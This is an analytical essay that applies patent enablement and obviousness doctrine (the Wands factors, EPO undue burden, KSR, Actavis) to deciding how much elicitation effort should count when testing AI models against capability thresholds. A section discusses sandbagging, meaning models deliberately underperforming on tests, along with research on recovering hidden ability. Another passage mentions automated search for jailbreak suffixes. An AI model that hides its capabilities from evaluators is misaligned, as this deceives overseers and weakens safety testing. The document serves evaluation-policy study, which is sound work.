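The court took its list of considerations from *Ex parte Forman*, a decision of the patent office's board in 1986. The eight Wands factors are:

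- the quantity of experimentation: how many trials, and how much time and money, the skilled person still needs
- the direction or guidance given: how far the inventor explains what to try
- working examples: whether the inventor reports work actually done, or only predicts results
- the nature of the invention: what subject it concerns, and so which field's habits are relevant
- the state of the prior art: what people in the field knew when the inventor applied
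- the relative skill of those in the art: how able the people are who would follow the patent
- the predictability of the art: whether they can foresee the next result from earlier ones
- the breadth of the claims: how much the patent covers, since a broader claim requires more teaching

According to the USPTO manual, an examiner must weigh the evidence as a whole and may not reject an application on one factor while ignoring the others. For example, an examiner cannot reject an application for lacking working examples if every other factor favours it. The manual also lets examiners consider factors that are not on its list.

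The listed factors have no weights, and weights would be hard to assign because the factors overlap. A well-developed prior art makes results easier to predict, so a patent needs less guidance and fewer working examples. Scoring each factor separately and adding up the scores would count the same fact several times.

In *Enzo Biochem v. Calgene* (1999), several factors combined against patents on antisense technology, a way of controlling whether a gene is active. The inventor had applied it to three genes in the bacterium *E. coli* but claimed its use in a broad range of organisms. The Federal Circuit found that the patents gave little guidance and few examples for such broad claims, that the field was highly unpredictable, and that adapting the method to other cells would take a great deal of work. The court also gave heavy weight to the inventor's own failures with other genes, which suggested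 that success with one gene did not carry over to another. In *Wands*, by contrast, the failures came early and stopped once the inventors had mastered the technique.

The list sets out what the parties should prove and what the judge must consider. It prevents a decision based on one convenient number, like the one the board attempted in *Wands*, but it does not establish in advance how much experimentation is too much.

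### Hours, months and man-years

Courts do sometimes mention amounts of work. The USPTO manual reports three that look as if they might form a scale:

| Case | Remaining work | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hirschfield v. Banner* (1978) | Writing a general computer program | Within four hours | Apparently reasonable |
| *United States v. Telectronics* (1988) | Studies to find the right dose | 6–12 months and about $50,000 | Not undue on these figures alone |
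| *White v. Vega* (1983) | Developing a particular program | One to two man-years | Clearly unreasonable |

The figures in *Telectronics* are for calendar time and money, while the figure in *White* is for labour, so together they do not establish a limit of about a year. Four programmers, for example, could finish a man-year of work in three months. If one person worked full time on the *Telectronics* studies for 12 months, that would also be a man-year, and the two courts would have reached opposite results on the same amount of labour.

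The skilled person also had different help in the two cases. The patent in *Telectronics* described a version with stainless steel electrodes and a method for determining the relation between dose and response, so the remaining months would go into following that method. In *White*, skilled programmers would have had to develop the program that the invention needed, which is a different burden from following a known procedure even if both take the same time.

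The court in *Telectronics* held only that the party attacking the patent had not proved its case with the figures it relied on. It did not approve a year of experiments for every invention, or even for every medical device. Such figures also depend on the tools available. A program that took a skilled programmer four hours in 1978 might take a few minutes now, or much longer for someone today who had to use 1978 equipment.

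The manual states that the courts have fixed "no exact numerical standard" for undue experimentation, but figures are still useful as evidence. In *In re Brandstadter* (1973), several witnesses stated that a skilled person could program the invention's controller, but the record did not show how many programmers this would take, how many hours they would need or how skilled they had to be. The court gave the statements some weight but found that they had too little support to establish the point. Someone who claims that a task is easy can therefore be expected to say how much work it takes, although no particular amount settles the question.

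### Rulings since 2023

The Supreme Court returned to enablement in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a case about broad antibody claims. It wrote of "reasonable" experimentation without mentioning the Wands factors, which raised the question of whether they still applied. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) instructed agency staff to keep using the factors in every field of technology. The guidelines do not have the force of law, but they quote the Federal Circuit's statement in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023) that it saw "no meaningful difference" between undue and unreasonable experimentation.

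The Federal Circuit has since continued to invalidate patents for lack of enablement. In *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo, Inc.* (December 2025), it held several of Seagen's claims invalid for lack of both enablement and an adequate written description. Its 2026 opinions in *Teva* and *Wyeth* still use undue experimentation as the standard but reach opposite results.

In *Teva*, decided in April, the patents covered the use of certain antibodies to treat headache. The antibodies block a protein called CGRP and have been "humanized", or altered so that the human immune system does not reject them. Eli Lilly argued that skilled people would have to make and screen a very large number of candidates. The Federal Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that making all of them would take undue experimentation, even if each step was routine. It still reversed the trial judge's decision to overturn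 a jury verdict for Teva. Antibodies against CGRP were already well known, humanizing them was routine, and the jury could find that every humanized version treated headache. Experimentation matters only so far as the claimed result requires it, and the patents claimed only the treatment, so making every antibody was "more akin to extra credit than a necessary research assignment".

*Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP*, which the Federal Circuit decided in July 2026, concerned drugs for lung cancers that had become resistant to earlier treatment. The claims required a daily dose that would have a therapeutic effect in a patient. The specification described laboratory tests of three compounds on cells and gave a projected daily range of about 1 to 1,000 milligrams, but it gave no dose that had worked in a person. For at least two of the compounds, the effective doses in the disclosed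 ranges were higher than patients could tolerate. The inventors had written that a skilled person would know the effective dose for each patient. The court held that a skilled person's knowledge can supplement the specification but cannot be the only source of what the claims specifically require, and that an unpredictable field requires correspondingly more guidance. Wyeth lost a jury award of $107.5 million.

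The National Law Review pointed out that the court did not rely on or discuss the Wands factors in *Wyeth*, and the *Teva* opinion does not name them either. The judges still considered matters on the list. They looked at the state of the art and the breadth of the claims in *Teva*, and at guidance, examples and predictability in *Wyeth*. The change is more in presentation than in substance, but it suggests that courts can assess undue experimentation without going through all eight factors in order.

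### Undue burden in Europe

European patent law has a similar standard. The EPO's boards of appeal interpret the sufficiency requirement in Article 83 of the European Patent Convention to mean that the skilled person must be able to carry out the invention without "undue burden". Some trial and error is acceptable, particularly in an unexplored field or where there are many technical difficulties.

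The boards have been more specific than American courts about what kind of trial and error is acceptable. In T 14/83, a decision on vinyl chloride resins, a board accepted that a process may occasionally fail if a few attempts are enough to turn the failure into success. Those attempts must stay within reasonable bounds and must not require an inventive step. In T 226/85, a case about bleaches, the board added that the skilled person needs information, from the patent or from common general knowledge, that leads necessarily and directly from the initial failures to success, which means that a failed attempt should show what to change next.

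In a random search, a failed attempt gives little indication of where to look next. For such searches, the board in T 226/85 required an acceptable statistical chance of success. In T 727/95, which concerned cellulose-producing microorganisms, a later board similarly held that relying on chance is an undue burden unless there is evidence that the lucky event happens, and can be recognised, often enough to guarantee success.

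The work in *Wands* contained both kinds of search. The early fusions failed while the inventors were learning the technique, and the failures stopped once they had learned it. Screening the cell lines was closer to a random search, since a line with the wrong class of antibody gave no hint of which frozen line to try next. An EPO board would probably have accepted both stages on Wands's figures, but the 2.8% rate would have been harder to judge because the European formula does not specify an acceptable chance of success. The formula does make explicit what the American list leaves implicit, that two searches of the same length can impose different burdens depending on whether the researcher learns from each failure.

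## The Wands factors applied to testing an AI model

Premise 3 is that a list of factors can limit the tester's effort. A tribunal enforcing a capability threshold would use the Wands factors to decide whether the reference elicitor could get the capability from the trained model without undue experimentation. If so, the capability counts and the developer's duty begins; otherwise it does not count, even though somebody might reach it eventually.

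Six of the eight factors then work roughly as they do in patent law, but predictability has the opposite effect. The effect of breadth depends on how drafters define the result.

| Wands factor | Counterpart in testing a model | Same effect as in patent law? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | Staff hours, tokens and money, including the cost of checking results | Yes |
| Guidance | Model documentation, published methods, shared harness code | Yes, whoever wrote it |
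| Working examples | Earlier successes on this model or similar ones | Yes, but a lack of examples proves little |
| Nature of the invention | The kind of task, and how easily the tester can check a result | Yes |
| State of the prior art | Public research and tools for elicitation | Yes |
| Relative skill | The skill of the reference elicitor | Yes, but drafters have to set it |
| Predictability | How well testers can foresee what more elicitation would yield | No, it reverses |
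| Breadth of the claims | The range of tasks the threshold covers | Depends on the wording |

### What carries over

In patent law, much of the guidance has to come from the inventor. Developers do not publish instructions for misusing their models, but attackers can use instructions written by anyone, so a threshold should count published guidance from any source. The amount of this guidance grows every year. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring advanced AI whose members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US, has issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators that covers elicitation.

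The USPTO manual cites *In re Ghiron* (1971) for the rule that a patent must explain any special apparatus its method needs, unless the apparatus is readily available. By the same rule, the reference elicitor could use any harness that the public can download. A harness that a laboratory keeps secret would count only if the elicitor could build something similar within the effort limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a checklist in July 2025 that comes close to a professional standard for such testing. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist, under which testers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, use tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report failed experiments so that colleagues do not repeat them. A tribunal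 could use such a checklist to recognise careless testing, but the summary does not specify how many hours or attempts are enough before a tester may stop.

Under the manual, a laboratory or animal test counts as a working example if it correlates with the use the patent claims, and the correlation need not be exact. This rule suits AI testing well because most tests of dangerous capabilities also only stand in for the real harm. A successful break-in on a practice network could therefore count as a working example of a break-in on a real one, unless someone gives a good reason to doubt the correlation. A lack of examples should carry less weight than it does in patent law, because it may be that nobody has tried to elicit the capability, or that someone has succeeded and not disclosed it.

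The nature of the task matters because it determines what a tester learns from failure. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The European boards of appeal drew much the same distinction when they accepted a search in which each failure shows what to change next. A hundred attempts are a lighter burden for an intruder, who finds out within seconds whether an exploit worked, than for an amateur growing a pathogen, who may wait days for an ambiguous result.

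Skill and quantity overlap more than in patent law, because money can partly replace skill. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which models read and write and companies charge for their use.) A drafter who limits the elicitor's skill but not the budget therefore places only a weak limit on elicitation.

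### The factor that works backwards

One example may support a broad patent claim in a predictable field such as mechanics, but it usually cannot in most of chemistry. Inventors there have to teach more, and any experimentation they leave to the reader is more likely to count as undue.

Elicitation is rather unpredictable. AISI's protocol describes it as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Results can also change without a new release. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

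A tribunal that copied the factor would have to treat this unpredictability as a reason to call further elicitation undue. It would then exclude capabilities from the threshold because they were hard to foresee, and the models people understood least would get the lightest treatment.

The factor makes sense in patent law because the applicant wants a monopoly, and any doubt about whether the teaching works counts against granting it. Under a capability threshold, the developer wants to be free to release a model or keep building it, but copying the factor would resolve doubt in the developer's favour. The *Chiron* rule on new technology would give the wrong result for the same reason.

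Drafters could fix this most simply by deleting the factor. The assessment would still reflect some of what it covers, because erratic results lower the success rate and increase the number of attempts needed. But the tribunal would have no reason to be more careful with a poorly understood model than with a familiar one.

Drafters could also reverse the factor, so that unpredictability counts in favour of finding the capability within reach. But the reversed factor would favour that finding in nearly every case, even where nobody had seen any sign of the capability. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation restricts useful models for no benefit, and that people may then distrust the evaluation when a real risk appears.

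A more moderate option is a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The margin could grow with the disagreement between competent testers, so that a model two teams scored very differently would trigger the duty earlier than one they scored alike.

The repair closest to patent law is to require more evidence from developers when a field is less predictable. In a familiar field, a few well-run attempts that fail might be enough to clear a model. In an unfamiliar one, the developer would have to try more methods, with larger budgets, before failure was strong evidence. This repair is probably the best of the four, and drafters could combine it with a margin, but the newest kinds of model would need the most testing.

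### What a larger budget buys

AI testers have better data on the quantity of experimentation than on any other Wands factor. For years, a larger token budget rarely changed a result, because models got stuck early and stayed stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that this changed for the best models around November 2025. On cybersecurity tasks, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

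This is awkward for a patent-style test, because courts judge experimentation partly by what people in the field normally do. The USPTO manual cites a ruling that even complex experimentation is not necessarily undue if people in the field typically do it. A tribunal that took evaluators' usual budgets as the norm would have set the limit far below what the models could use, and below what an attacker might readily spend. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

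About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, which could take it over a threshold. That is a little over five points per doubling. AISI cautions that its samples are too small for precise success rates, and that results from METR, which measures AI abilities, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

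In its July results, AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task could take a skilled person before a model's chance of completing it fell below 80%. For the best models, this was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a threshold test capped at 10 million would have cleared all of those models.

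AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets," which testers would find by raising the budget until a larger one no longer lets the model do harder tasks. This would give a principled stopping point on a test like HealthBench, but not on one where performance is still rising at the largest budget tried, as it was on the simulated networks at 100 million tokens.

There the limit on effort has to come from a description of the adversary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. The high-compute end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low-compute end shows what people with little money could achieve. Testers could therefore run the test once and read off a result for each adversary the drafters had in mind. Even the result at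 the high-compute end is a lower bound, because the researchers deliberately used only simple techniques: larger budgets, summaries of earlier work, and repeated submissions. They also found that the benefit of each technique varied by benchmark. For instance, spreading the budget over several short attempts helped most on tasks with no lasting environment to work in. An effort limit that specifies only a total number of tokens therefore allows the tester to use them ineffectively.

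A limit on tokens is also different from a limit on money. According to AISI prices quoted in Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the models priced there finished the attack, so these figures are the cost of an attempt. A $100 limit would allow one attempt with Opus and 84 with DeepSeek.

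Mathematics gives a cleaner view of the effect of budget, because a computer can check a proof with near certainty. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the total rose to five:

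| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If the reference elicitor may try several times, one of these problems is within reach at a limit of $100 per attempt, two at $300, four at $500, and all five at $700. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the harness originally applied the limit using an older model's prices, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 had spent $545 to $572. After the correction, Astra's $405 solution to problem 1 no longer counted, and its score fell from three problems to two.

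The cost of a success depends on which failures it includes. Irregular's measure, cost per success, divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $10,000 for the official run. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems, while the six successes on problem 74 cost $159 on average. An attacker who will take any target faces a cost closer to the average, but one who needs a particular target faces that target's cost, which may be very high or very low.

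Spending more did not always help. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve twelve of those 17 in the September attempts. The list includes solutions by any means, so it does not prove that Astra would have solved those twelve with more effort. But it does show how quickly a finding based on failed attempts can go out of date.

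A tribunal would know from the Wands factors what evidence about effort to collect, but the factors don't set a limit on effort when a model's performance keeps improving with more of it. Premise 3 is therefore only partly true, because the drafters must set that limit themselves.

### Nine graded outputs out of 143

An AI test could also produce data like those in *Wands*. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can write a working attack on a certain kind of system. They run the model 1,000 times, and an automatic filter marks 143 outputs as promising. Grading each output takes an expert a full day, so the testers have only nine graded, and four pass.

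If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| What counts as one experiment | Success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the model | 4 of 1,000, or 0.4% | 748 |
| One promising output, graded or not | 4 of 143, or 2.8% | 106 |
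| One graded output | 4 of 9, or 44% | 6 |
| One whole project | 1 of 1 | Not calculable from one trial |

Suppose the effort limit is 30 days of an expert's time. At a success rate of 2.8%, the elicitor needs 106 days of grading, so the capability doesn't count. It does count at 44%, where grading takes six days, even though the test records are identical. A limit of "100 attempts" would be no clearer. The first two rows describe the same work, since 748 runs would produce about 107 promising outputs to grade.

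The court in *Wands* refused to count untested cell lines as failures, and the reason for refusing is stronger with ungraded model outputs. Under the patent office's way of counting, a developer could lower the success rate and make a model look safer just by generating more outputs without grading them. The 2.8% is a worst case for the elicitor and should not be the estimate.

The 44% is also open to doubt, as it was in *Wands*, because the nine may not be a random sample. If the experts graded the best-looking outputs first, the rate for the rest is probably lower. Choosing the nine at random would take the testers no extra work. The usual 95% confidence interval would then run from about 14% to 79%, and even at 14% the elicitor would need only 21 attempts, which still fits within the 30-day limit. A random sample would therefore settle this case.

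The court in *Wands* treated the whole procedure as its unit. The closest equivalent in model testing is a complete project, in which a team builds a harness, runs the model, filters the outputs and checks them. This is probably the right unit for a threshold, because a real attacker would plan and pay for the work as a complete project. But testers can rarely afford to run many. At 95% confidence, even three successes out of three, as in *Wands*, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. One success out of one is compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

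The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which can be misleading, as Epoch's results show. Among the problems that Astra attempted more than once, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 7.3%. At that rate, 40 attempts would give a 95% chance of solving any given problem. But Astra solved problem 74 on every attempt and never solved 56 of the others. Testers should estimate a separate success rate for each task.

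### Models that underperform on purpose

Unlike a patent, which reads the same to everyone, a model may perform worse in a test than it does elsewhere. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it could arise. A model might come to avoid showing abilities that would lead people to restrict its use. A developer might cause it by accident, in a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability. A bad actor might train a model to fail the tests.

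None of the eight *Wands* factors covers a model that fails a test on purpose, because under all of them a failed experiment counts as evidence of difficulty. The inventors' failed cell fusions in *Wands* had an innocent explanation, and the cells could not have failed deliberately.

Most of the evidence on recovering hidden ability comes from models that researchers trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues gave one team five models, some of which another team had trained this way. After up to 160 person-hours of reading outputs, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the first team classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

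Recovering the ability was easier than identifying the sandbagging models. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on examples from other tasks did not work. Single-answer training also improved some of the honest models, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. This matters less for a threshold, which concerns what the model can do, not whether it was sandbagging. A model can learn very little from one example, so the ability behind most of the gain was presumably there already.

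Newer methods act on a model's internal workings. Reference-grafting, for example, changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without altering the trained model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reported that it recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did on eleven locked models. An earlier benchmark had found that editing internal activity failed where fine-tuning worked. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reported that switching off selected internal components also recovered hidden ability, with little loss of performance when the model was not holding back.

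These results are encouraging but may not extend to a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock, and their sandbagging models all came from one base model and were tested on questions with clear right answers. Training on correct answers also requires someone to know them, which may be impossible for capabilities that exceed those of human experts.

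*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for flaws. The first problem is the main risk for a threshold test. The second would also matter if the testers in the earlier example ran short of expert time and let another model grade the remaining 134 outputs.

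Drafters need more than an effort limit in hours or tokens. A tester who can only send prompts might spend ten times the budget on a sandbagging model and learn nothing, while one who can fine-tune it might need only one example. The threshold should therefore allow the reference elicitor to fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings. Since the Wands list is open-ended, drafters could also add a ninth factor: whether the model could be failing deliberately. If a developer refused to let testers fine-tune or examine the model, the developer's record of failed attempts would deserve little weight.

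Some thresholds concern what a model might do on its own initiative. For those, the difficulty of eliciting an ability is the wrong measure, because a model that conceals an ability from its testers may still be able to use it.

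## Enablement and obviousness: following instructions or finding the method unaided

The work needed to elicit an ability also depends on what the tester knows at the start. Someone who already has the right prompt can type it in seconds, while someone who has to find it may search for months without success. An effort limit of, say, 200 hours is therefore a very different standard for each. Patent law tests the two cases separately, using enablement for a skilled person who has the patent's instructions and obviousness for one who has only the prior art.

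Holbrook and Janis mention that one of them has even argued that "obviousness is enablement", because an invention is obvious when the prior art as a whole already teaches the public to make it. On this view, both tests concern whether the skilled person could make the invention, and they differ only in the material that person starts with. This view is helpful for AI testing, but it leaves out motive. Enablement takes the goal as given, whereas a court judging obviousness also asks whether the skilled person would have had any reason to pursue it.

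### The American test for obviousness

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told judges to establish what the prior art contained, how the claimed invention differed from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. Judges use these findings to decide whether the invention was obvious. They may also consider other evidence, such as commercial success or other people's failed attempts to solve the problem.

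The Supreme Court kept this framework in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). Teleflex had the exclusive licence to a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed part of the assembly. An earlier patent already showed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and Chevrolet was already attaching ready-made sensors to the pedals of its trucks. The Federal Circuit nevertheless overturned a ruling that the combination was obvious. It reasoned that the earlier patent addressed a different problem and so would not have led an engineer to add a sensor. The Supreme Court rejected this approach as too rigid. It held that combining familiar parts by known methods is likely to be obvious if the result is predictable. Fed Circuit Blog's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* quotes the court's reason, which was that exclusive rights over "the results of ordinary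 innovation" might hold back progress.

The Supreme Court also rejected the Federal Circuit's reliance on an old rule that an invention is not obvious merely because it was "obvious to try". In a passage that KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton* reproduces, the Court held that a skilled person who needs to solve a problem and has "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions" has good reason to try them. If one of them works as expected, finding it probably took only ordinary skill.

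The Federal Circuit described two limits on this argument in *In re O'Farrell* (1988) and applied them again after *KSR* in *In re Kubin* (2009). An invention is not obvious if the skilled person would have had to vary every parameter, or work through a large number of choices, with no indication of which were likely to succeed. It is also not obvious if a new technology looked promising but the prior art gave only general guidance on how to get from it to the invention.

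The inventors in both cases lost anyway. O'Farrell's claims covered a way of making bacteria produce a chosen protein. Two of the three inventors had already published a paper that explained most of the method, suggested this use and gave evidence that it might work. The court held the claims obvious because obviousness requires only a reasonable expectation of success, not certainty. In *Kubin*, the applicants claimed the gene for a protein found on certain immune cells. Nobody could have predicted the gene's sequence, but researchers already knew the protein and had a standard laboratory method for finding its gene. The court also held the gene obvious.

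*Kubin* has a close parallel in AI testing. Adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to a request makes a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Nobody could guess such a string, and looking for one by hand would be the kind of blind search that *O'Farrell* excludes. But in 2023 Zou and colleagues published an algorithm that finds these strings automatically on open-weight models. If the algorithm usually works on a given model, a skilled person with that model has a standard method and a good chance of success, even though the string is unpredictable. A court that followed *Kubin* would probably call the string obvious.

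### Routine research in Britain

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Actavis v. ICOS* (2019). An earlier patent had disclosed the drug tadalafil as a treatment for erectile dysfunction. ICOS later patented a low dose of up to 5 mg a day, which still worked and had fewer side effects. The trial judge found that a skilled team developing the drug would have started with higher doses and been surprised to find that the effect levelled off between 25 mg and 100 mg. The team would then very likely have tested 10 mg and 5 mg. An expert for Lilly, which defended the patent, accepted that the decision to test the lower doses was "a no brainer".

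Even so, the trial judge upheld the patent, partly because the team would not have expected 5 mg to be effective. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and the Supreme Court agreed, since the team's expectations mattered little if it would have run the test anyway.

The Supreme Court set out ten considerations and treated none as decisive. They include the cost of the research, how routine it is, what judgement calls the team has to make, and whether the team has a motive to do it. Many possible paths are often a sign that an invention was not obvious, but more than one path can be obvious at once.

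American courts put more weight on the expectation of success than British courts do, but the British approach suits AI testing better. Testers who follow AISI's protocol run a new model through every prompting technique that might help to find out what works, much as a drug company tests a range of doses. If one of these techniques brings out a dangerous ability, the developer should not be able to argue that the success was unexpected.

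The court also relied on a symmetry between the two tests. The earlier tadalafil patent was valid only if a skilled team could carry it out, using routine trial and error where necessary. The same routine work therefore had to count when the court asked what that patent made obvious. Drafters of a threshold who allow the reference elicitor six months to get a published method working likewise have no good reason to allow only a week to look for an unpublished one.

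### One skilled person or two

American courts use the same skilled person to judge enablement and obviousness. In *The Ghost in the Patent System*, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022) argue that the skilled person for enablement should be less knowledgeable, because the two tests have different purposes. Obviousness is meant to deny patents on steps that active researchers would have taken anyway, while enablement is meant to teach people who want to use the invention. If courts adopted this view, inventors would have to disclose more.

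Holbrook and Janis object that the definition contains a policy choice about how much the law should require inventors to disclose, which Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen do not justify. Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, is also unconvinced, pointing out that a patent must enable people to "make and use" the invention, so a person who can only use things of that kind seems the wrong reader. Teaching such people to make the invention as well would lengthen patents without much benefit to the public. Congress also brought the tests closer together in 2011 by moving the date for judging obviousness to the filing date, which courts already used for enablement.

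Golden notes that the American statute's rule on obviousness refers to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", while its rule on enablement refers to "any person skilled in the art". Courts treat the phrases as equivalent, but "any" could mean that a patent need only enable the most skilled person in the field, or that it must enable even the least skilled. Golden prefers the second, stricter reading, because a patent that only an elite can follow does little to spread the invention. A capability threshold that covered whatever "any skilled person" can elicit would be ambiguous in the same way. It could be triggered by a single gifted attacker, or only if every competent tester succeeded.

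Lord Justice Jacob gave a different reason for using two skilled persons in *Schlumberger v. EMGS*, which WIPO Lex reproduces. Oil companies could use sound waves to find layers of porous rock under the seabed, but could not tell without drilling whether a layer contained oil or only salt water. EMGS patented a way to tell using an electromagnetic technique called CSEM. A small group of academics knew CSEM well, and there were only two suitable sets of equipment in the world. Carrying out the patent required both an exploration geophysicist and a CSEM expert.

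EMGS conceded that a CSEM expert, if asked about the idea, would have thought it worth a try. If the court had assumed that both experts were already on the same team, the invention would therefore have looked obvious. Jacob refused to assume this, because bringing the two fields together was the invention. The question was instead whether the geophysicist would have thought of asking the CSEM expert, or whether the CSEM expert would have known of the geophysicist's problem and seen the answer. Once the patent was public, readers knew that they needed both experts.

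Jacob had written in *Halliburton v. Smith* four years earlier that the skilled person must be the same for both tests. In *Schlumberger* he said that this was generally true but not a rule of law. According to 11 South Square's *Schlumberger Holdings v Electromagnetic Geoservices*, the parties settled before the UK Supreme Court could hear an appeal, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point.

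For AI testing, one reference elicitor seems better than two, because the same attacker may follow a published method one day and look for a new one the next without becoming less skilled. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's less capable reader is closer to the reference user than to the elicitor. *Schlumberger* is more useful as a warning about teams. Drafters can safely assume that a machine learning engineer will work with a virologist or a network intruder, because the testing literature already treats biology and cybersecurity as areas of risk. For a field that nobody has yet connected with AI, they would first have to ask whether the engineer or the field's expert would think of contacting the other.

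### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, published by Kojima and colleagues in May 2022, reported that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, raised an OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. The sentence adds little now, because companies have trained their leading models to reason before they answer since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But it makes a good test case because five words had a large effect on an unchanged model.

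Suppose a rule had taken effect at a score of 50%. After publication, enablement is easy to show, because anyone could copy the sentence and pass that score within minutes. Before publication, the prior art already pointed to prompts that would have passed. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that large models do much better at arithmetic when the prompt includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. When Kojima and colleagues gave the same model eight such examples, it scored 93%. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell had suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", without measuring its effect. The model scored 72.2% when Kojima and colleagues tested that prompt.

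So the skilled person, who by definition knows the literature, could have elicited the ability before May 2022. A real tester who had missed those papers would have reported 17.7% in good faith. The threshold question differs here from the patent question, because a court must ask whether the particular invention claimed was obvious, while any route to the ability is enough for a threshold.

The five-word sentence was itself probably obvious after Wei and colleagues' paper. Once people knew that written-out reasoning helped, asking for it directly was a natural next step that took almost no effort to try. The exact wording mattered little, since six of the phrasings Kojima and colleagues tried raised the score above 70%. The best objection is that nobody yet knew whether a model would reason well without examples. An American court would give that uncertainty some weight, and a British court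 less.

Without the earlier papers, nobody would have had instructions to follow, and the two tests could have given different results. An American court might have found the sentence non-obvious, because under *O'Farrell* a promising field with only general guidance is not enough. A British court would have asked whether testers routinely tried different phrasings. If they did, it could have found the sentence obvious however uncertain the outcome. As soon as the papers were published, this doubtful case would have become trivial.

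### Failed attempts and simultaneous discoveries

Courts often check their view of obviousness against what people in the field did. In *Schlumberger*, Jacob put the question as "if it was obvious, why was it not done before?" He discussed *Haberman v. Jackel* (1999), a case about a toddler's cup with a valve that stopped it leaking when dropped. Trainer cups and valves of that type had existed for years, and parents had put up with the spills. The cup's commercial success persuaded the court that the idea had not been obvious, since anyone who had thought of it earlier would have found a large market.

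In *Haberman*, Mr Justice Laddie listed questions to ask before drawing such a conclusion, including whether people in the trade knew of the problem and thought it worth solving, how many were looking for a solution, and whether the necessary materials were available at a reasonable price. A long period without a solution proves little if nobody was trying or if trying cost too much.

Failed attempts at elicitation need the same scrutiny. A tribunal would have to find out whether the testers wanted to succeed, could fine-tune the model, and could pay for enough computing time. AISI's results with larger token budgets, for example, showed that failures at the usual budgets were partly due to testers' habits. In *Haberman* the problem had gone unsolved for years, but few people will have tried to elicit a given capability from a model released three weeks ago, and failures with its predecessor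 are weak evidence about it.

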